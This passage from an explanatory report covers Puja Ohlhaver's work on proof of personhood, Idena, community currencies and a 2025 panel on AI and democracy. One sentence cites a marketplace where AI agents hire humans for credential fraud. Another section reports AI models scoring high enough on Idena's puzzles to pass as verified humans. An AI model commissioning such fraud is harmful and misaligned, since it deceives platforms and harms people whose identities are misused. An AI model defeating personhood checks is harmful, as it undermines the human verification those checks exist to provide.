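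More recent work by Porcelli (2026) aims to make renting identities more expensive. *Clear Human Web* cites Idena as a warning and proposes that Europeans use their state-issued digital identity to obtain a fixed number of anonymous tokens, which they would spend when visiting websites. Someone who rented out all their tokens could give a buyer only that many identities on any one site. The limit would hold only if digital wallets restricted each person to one pseudonym with the issuer, which they don't do yet. A buyer could also rent from many people. Porcelli mentions a marketplace where AI agents hire humans for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25.

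One possible deterrent is to let a buyer steal the seller's secret, which would make renting out a token dangerous. Idena's workers already faced a similar risk if they shared their keys, and it did not stop them. The threat might work better with a national identity, since people understand its value.

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) combines official credentials with ones that people issue to each other to record their reputation and real-world dealings. This is closer to Ohlhaver's emphasis on social ties, although a puppeteer could tell 500 workers to vouch for one another. The computer scientist Bryan Ford lists a 2025 work on "coercion-resistant registration" for electronic voting among his research (Ford, *Personhood*). Such registration aims to keep anyone who bribes or threatens a voter from being sure they control the vote.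 It addresses the stage at which some of Idena's operators took the keys.

### Can AI solve the puzzles now?

Ohlhaver and colleagues say that the puzzles kept out bots from August 2019 to May 2022, but warn that newer AI models might change this. They report no direct test of whether the suspicious accounts were bots, which would have been useful because a bot in a pool could leave much the same transaction record as a paid worker. AI was already getting closer to human accuracy. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a 2020 survey by Siddarth, Ivliev, Siri and colleagues, including Berman, put human accuracy at 95% and the results of AI teams at 60% to 76%.

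Plesner and colleagues later tested AI models on puzzles from Idena's early sessions. The best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, got 77.9% right working from written descriptions of the pictures. Combining the answers of 15 models raised this to 85.2%, compared with 95.3% for humans. Idena requires 75% for "verified" status, which is enough to earn rewards and vote, and 92% for "human" status. Even these models, from 2024 or earlier, could therefore have passed as verified users.

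No published test of newer models on the puzzles has been found. The puzzles in the test predate August 2022, when Idena added visual noise to its pictures to confuse AI, so the current ones may be somewhat harder. But AI has improved so much since 2024 that it would be unwise to rely on the puzzles. If a model can pass the sessions, an operator no longer has to find and pay 500 people, and the limit on scale disappears too.

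## What has she worked on since 2024, and what does she say about AI?

Since 2024, Ohlhaver has proposed a tool for finding agreement on social networks and a new kind of community currency. She has also argued that AI should belong to many groups instead of a few companies. *Compressed to 0* listed her in 2024 as an independent researcher, and she is a member of GETTING-Plurality, a research network at Harvard.

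### Her role at Harvard

GETTING-Plurality stands for Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality. Its members study how democracies should govern new technology and how they could use it to govern better. Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics launched the network, led by the political theorist Danielle Allen, according to the center's *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*. Weyl was among the first members, and RadicalxChange was an outside partner. The network is now part of the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation at the Harvard Kennedy School.

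The latest evidence of Ohlhaver's membership is probably the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation's *Technology & Democracy* page, which lists her as a network member and describes her as "Researcher & Lawyer". The page has no date, but it gives a co-director's term as February 2024 to January 2026, so the lab probably updated it around the end of that term or later. Ohlhaver's own entry could be older. Membership doesn't imply a job at Harvard, since other members work for Microsoft, Coinbase and other universities. The lab's lists of its own staff, members and alumni include Paula Berman, who co-wrote the Idena study, as a policy fellow for 2026–27, but they don't include Ohlhaver. No source found shows that she is Harvard faculty or staff.

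### Community Posts

Ohlhaver presented a mechanism called Community Posts at Devcon on 12 November 2024. In the abstract of *Common Knowledge Machines* (Ohlhaver, 2024), she argues that people need common knowledge before they can act together, and that polarisation makes common knowledge harder to form.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose 70 of a town's 100 shopkeepers would close early during heatwaves, but only if most of the others did too. If each shopkeeper gets a private letter with this figure, they all know it, but none can be sure that the others got the letter. An announcement at a public meeting makes the figure common knowledge, because everyone sees everyone else hear it. On social media, people with different views often see different posts, so few announcements there become common knowledge.

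Community Posts is meant to help people "identify divides, bridge them and find common ground" using diversification and zero-knowledge proofs. The abstract doesn't explain how the two fit together. Diversification probably means giving more weight to a post whose supporters come from different groups, much as "Decentralized Society" discounts donations from similar donors.

The proofs could let people show which group they belong to without giving their names. Usually, a group publishes its members' public keys, each of which pairs with a private key that the member keeps secret. A member then proves that they hold one of the matching private keys, without showing which. The proof includes a code that would repeat if the same person voted twice. Readers could then see, for example, that 30 union members and 25 managers support a post, without any manager having to publicly admit agreeing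 with the union.

This would help most where people are afraid to break with their own side, but it protects them only if the group is large. If a company has three managers and all three support the post, everyone knows how each voted. The proofs also can't show whether people are acting freely. An operator who held the keys of 50 people in each group, as Idena's operators held their workers' keys, could make an unpopular idea look like common ground. Ohlhaver's abstract doesn't report any test of the mechanism.

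### PCARE: paying for attention or for influence

Ohlhaver's next proposal, in her January 2025 paper *Community Currencies*, is the Plural Community Asset Resource Exchange (PCARE), which uses money to deal with attention and influence. The abstract, reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Plural Community Asset Resource Exchange*, describes a model with two currencies. Members can transfer one to buy things and to gain attention. The other is a stake that gives its holder influence over the community, and nobody can transfer it or take it back. Both use the same unit of account, so a member has to choose between them.

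The abstract contains no formulas, so the numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose Mira has 100 units of her town's currency and wants a playground on an empty lot. She pays neighbors 60 units to come and hear her plan, and stakes the other 40 for votes. Her neighbors can now spend or stake the 60 units themselves, so by paying them she has also given them the means to outvote her. Staking all 100 would have given her more votes but left her no money to persuade anyone, while spending all 100 would have let her reach more people but left her with no votes.

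The stake is permanent to discourage people from leaving. With ordinary voting tokens, someone can buy in, vote for a plan that enriches them at the community's expense, and sell before the damage shows. Under PCARE, they couldn't sell the stake. This favors people who expect to stay, but it would also discourage staking by students and renters, who have to live with the town's decisions too.

Ohlhaver hopes that the model will spread power more evenly, according to the podcast Epicenter, which interviewed her in an episode that Metacast dates to 1 March 2025. The episode summary contrasts a Pareto distribution of power with a Gaussian one, a bell curve in which most people are near the average. In a Pareto distribution where the top 20% of people have 80% of the power, the top 1% have about half of it. If power were distributed like IQ scores, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation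 of 15, the top 1% would have about 1.4%.

A permanent stake doesn't produce this result by itself. If everyone stakes the same share of their money, influence will be just as unequal as wealth. Suppose a rich neighbor has 10,000 units and, like Mira, stakes 40% of them. The outcome depends on how the community turns stakes into votes:

| Voting rule | Mira stakes 40 | Neighbor stakes 4,000 | Neighbor splits 4,000 among 100 accounts |
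|---|---|---|---|
| Votes equal the stake | 40 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Votes equal the square root of the stake | 6.3 | 63 | 632 |

The square-root rule cuts the neighbor's advantage from 100 to 1 to 10 to 1, but only if the town can stop the neighbor from opening extra accounts. With 100 accounts, the advantage is 100 to 1 again. A community that wants a bell curve would therefore have to prevent one person from controlling many accounts, which Idena failed to do, or use discounts based on social ties. Making the stake non-transferable would not stop bribery, since voters could still take money to vote a certain way.

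Permanent stakes could also leave too little currency in circulation. If members staked a tenth of the remaining money each year, only about 35% would still be circulating after ten years. The town could issue more, but this would reduce the value of people's savings. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls the choice of design principles for community currencies an open problem, and lists the speed of circulation among the features that earlier researchers recommended. PCARE would need to balance that speed against the permanence of its stakes.

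No trial of PCARE has been found. RadicalxChange tested the closest design, a separate community currency, in 2024 at two temporary "pop-up villages", Edge Esmeralda in California and Edge City Lanna in Thailand. Members deposit ordinary money in a shared pool, receive local currency, and pay a tax if they change it back, according to RadicalxChange's *Plural Money*. PCARE's stake works like a 100% exit tax on the amount staked.

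RadicalxChange sees the first pilot as a sign that such a currency is viable, but gives no figures for how much people used it. It also warns that members lose interest when there isn't enough to buy, and may feel trapped if the tax is too high. These warnings probably apply to PCARE too. A test in a temporary village can show that the software works and that people will try the currency, but it can't show whether members would still want a permanent stake after five years.

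### Why user control is not enough

In 2025, Ohlhaver discussed AI and democracy on a panel at the LibCon2025 conference. The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* contains the full transcript. The panel probably took place in August, since one speaker mentioned that ChatGPT 5 had just come out. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology news site Techdirt, chaired it. The other speakers were Saffron Huang, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and Clay Shirky, a vice provost at New York University.

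Masnick argued that technology helps democracy when its users control it. Ohlhaver replied that control is only half of power and information is the other. She cited cryptocurrency as a warning, because its designers focused on giving people control of their own wallets. In her view, the result was an economy that runs on social media attention, where people trade worthless coins, scammers get rich and poor people get poorer.

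This example shows that control doesn't protect people from bad information, since someone can fully control a wallet and still spend everything in it on a worthless coin. But it doesn't show that user control caused the speculation, because people also buy bad investments through banks and brokers. Idena would have been better evidence for her view, since some of its workers may have had their own keys without knowing what the keys were for.

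Huang doubted that individual control and group life conflict much. People want to be social, she said, so a tool that makes groups more effective also gives individuals more of what they want. Ohlhaver would probably accept this, since she said at the start that she favored agency. She objects instead to designers who give people control but do nothing about the information they act on.

### Finding agreement with Polis and Talk to the City

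Ohlhaver's remedy starts with giving online groups a voice in democracy, alongside places. She argued that it made sense for representatives to speak for places when the American constitution was written, because information was mostly local. People now get much of their information from online groups that cut across places.

Polis, an existing tool, groups people who vote alike, while another, Talk to the City, groups the opinions themselves. Ohlhaver said grouping opinions reveals common ground faster. AI can then draft "bridging statements" that both sides might accept.

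Huang explained that Polis looks for statements with fairly high average agreement across all groups, to protect minorities. Suppose 900 people are in one group and 100 in another. If 95% of the large group and 10% of the small one support a statement, it has 86.5% support overall but averages only 52.5% across the two groups. A statement with 70% support in each group ranks higher because it averages 70%, even though it has less support overall.

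Ohlhaver said that "one person one vote" misses something because many people get their opinions from the same sources. "Decentralized Society" bases its discounts on the same reasoning, but here she applied it more cautiously. She described Polis and similar tools as processes that run alongside legislatures and help lawmakers find compromises, so they wouldn't take away anyone's vote.

Her main examples came from Taiwan. After a court ruled in favor of same-sex marriage and voters opposed it in a referendum, she said, Polis helped find a compromise, a separate law that gave couples the rights they wanted without redefining marriage. She also said that Polis helped taxi drivers get better terms when Taiwan regulated Uber. Both laws may have benefited from the process, but she didn't show that it caused them. The ruling and the referendum left lawmakers few options besides a separate marriage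 law, so they might have written one without Polis.

There is less evidence for her more recent examples. She said that voters and parties used Talk to the City through a WhatsApp group during a recent election for governor of Tokyo, and that candidates could see where people agreed. She probably meant the 2024 election, in which Takahiro Anno, an independent candidate and software engineer, used the tool to collect ideas for his platform. Anno came fifth, which is a poor measure of the tool because it was meant to improve his platform rather than win votes. Her other example was Engaged California, a state program that asked residents for their views after wildfires. She gave no results for either example, and Huang said she was still waiting to see results from Engaged California.

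Ohlhaver also rejected the common view that governments must choose between participation and speed. She thinks technology can make taking part in politics as quick and fun as using a market, while keeping the legitimacy of democratic government. Software can collect and sort thousands of opinions faster than public meetings can. But someone still has to choose between good ideas that can't all be paid for, and this may take as long as before.

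An informal experiment by Huang suggests that speed has a drawback as well. Before the November 2024 elections, she asked volunteers at Anthropic to study a California ballot. Half used the company's AI model, Claude, and the others read the documents and could use Google. The Claude group understood the main effects of each measure better and in less time, but knew less about the surrounding details. This is weak evidence, since Huang gave no numbers and Anthropic employees are not typical voters, but Ohlhaver offered less.

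### Masnick's objections

Masnick raised two objections. The first was that bad actors could use the language of pluralism for anti-democratic ends, either by distorting a discussion from within or by owning the platform where it takes place. He gave Elon Musk's political use of Twitter as an example.

Ohlhaver replied that it is hard to tell cooperation from collusion, and that people tend to judge bad actors by whether they agree with them. She also argued that the influence of owners like Musk and Mark Zuckerberg limits how far their platforms can grow, because users who dislike it leave for other sites. In her view, giving up some power would be good for business, because an owner who let groups of participants help choose features and write rules could attract more people.

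This doesn't answer the part of the objection about people who distort a discussion from within. Ohlhaver's own research shows how they could do it, since anyone who controls several hundred accounts could invent a group, or invent support for a statement in every group. Her answer about owners holds only if they want growth more than influence. When Masnick asked whether Zuckerberg saw such a trade-off, she said he should. Huang pointed out that some people are now rich enough to buy a platform and lose money on it, and that they care more about influence. Ohlhaver's argument is more convincing for a company that needs new users than for an owner like that.

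Masnick's second objection was that few institutions used Polis even though it had existed for about a decade, because people in power have little reason to use it. Ohlhaver again appealed to the owners' interest in growth. Masnick later suggested that success in Taiwan had needed technology, a social movement and a willing government, and asked whether investing in one or two of these could lead to the others. Ohlhaver said she didn't know.

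Huang's more practical answer was to find an organisation with a real decision to make and persuade it to use the tool. She described a project in which about 1,000 Americans used Polis to choose rules for an AI model, and Anthropic trained a model on those rules. It performed as well as a model trained on rules the engineers had chosen, and it showed less social bias. She also said groups in many countries, including Brazil, had adapted Polis or related software. These projects show that the tools can influence decisions, but only where someone in charge has already agreed to listen. Huang called her own projects one-off efforts and wanted something more permanent.

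### Many AIs instead of a few

Ohlhaver does not want a few companies to own the most advanced AI models. She would prefer as many AIs as people have relationships, with agents that represent companies, faith groups and other communities and negotiate with one another. In the PCARE abstract, she claims that community currencies could "embed social context into neural networks" and help AI agents communicate with more awareness of that context. The abstract doesn't explain how a currency would change a neural network.

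On the panel, she also connected the currency to the problem of making sure that an agent serves the people it represents. She suggested making people choose between paying for attention and staking for influence, as in PCARE, and called this one of probably many mechanisms to try. Members of a church, for example, might stake currency to help decide what its agent asks for, while outsiders might pay to have the agent consider an offer. This would give a community a way to choose its agent's goals, but if most of these agents ran on models from the same three companies, those companies would still have much of the power that Ohlhaver wants to spread.

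She also wants AI companies to pay for data. She compared the present system to an oil economy like Venezuela's, where a few people control the resource and everyone else depends on handouts. She argued that if companies take people's data for free and AI then replaces their jobs, people will live on a universal basic income that someone else controls. She would rather let groups such as actors' or musicians' guilds bargain over their data. She sees data as between a private good and a public one, because people often create it together, as in a conversation. Access could depend on context, just as people show friends more of their homes than they show strangers.

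The case for bargaining is strongest when a group has something a developer can't easily replace. A guild of famous actors could refuse to license new recordings, and a developer who wanted those voices would have to negotiate. People who write ordinary messages have much less bargaining power, because a developer can use someone else's. Huang thought paying people for data was a good idea in principle, but said it had been hard to make work. Ohlhaver insisted there was a way, but did not explain how to divide the money, a question that "Decentralized Society" had also left open.

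She also spoke about spreading control over AI in *Decentralization in the age of AI*, a recorded talk for the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. The talk has no clear date, but it may predate her Devcon talk because the event profile places GETTING-Plurality at the Safra Center. The summary, which she may not have written, raises concern about whether AI systems share human values. It warns that central control could concentrate power and amplify bias, and presents decentralised governance as an alternative.

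Among the sources found, that summary comes closest to discussing AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In these sources, Ohlhaver does not discuss technical methods for alignment or the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Her proposals deal with who should choose an AI's goals. A community could vote on what its agent should do, but the agent's developers would still need a way to make it follow those instructions.
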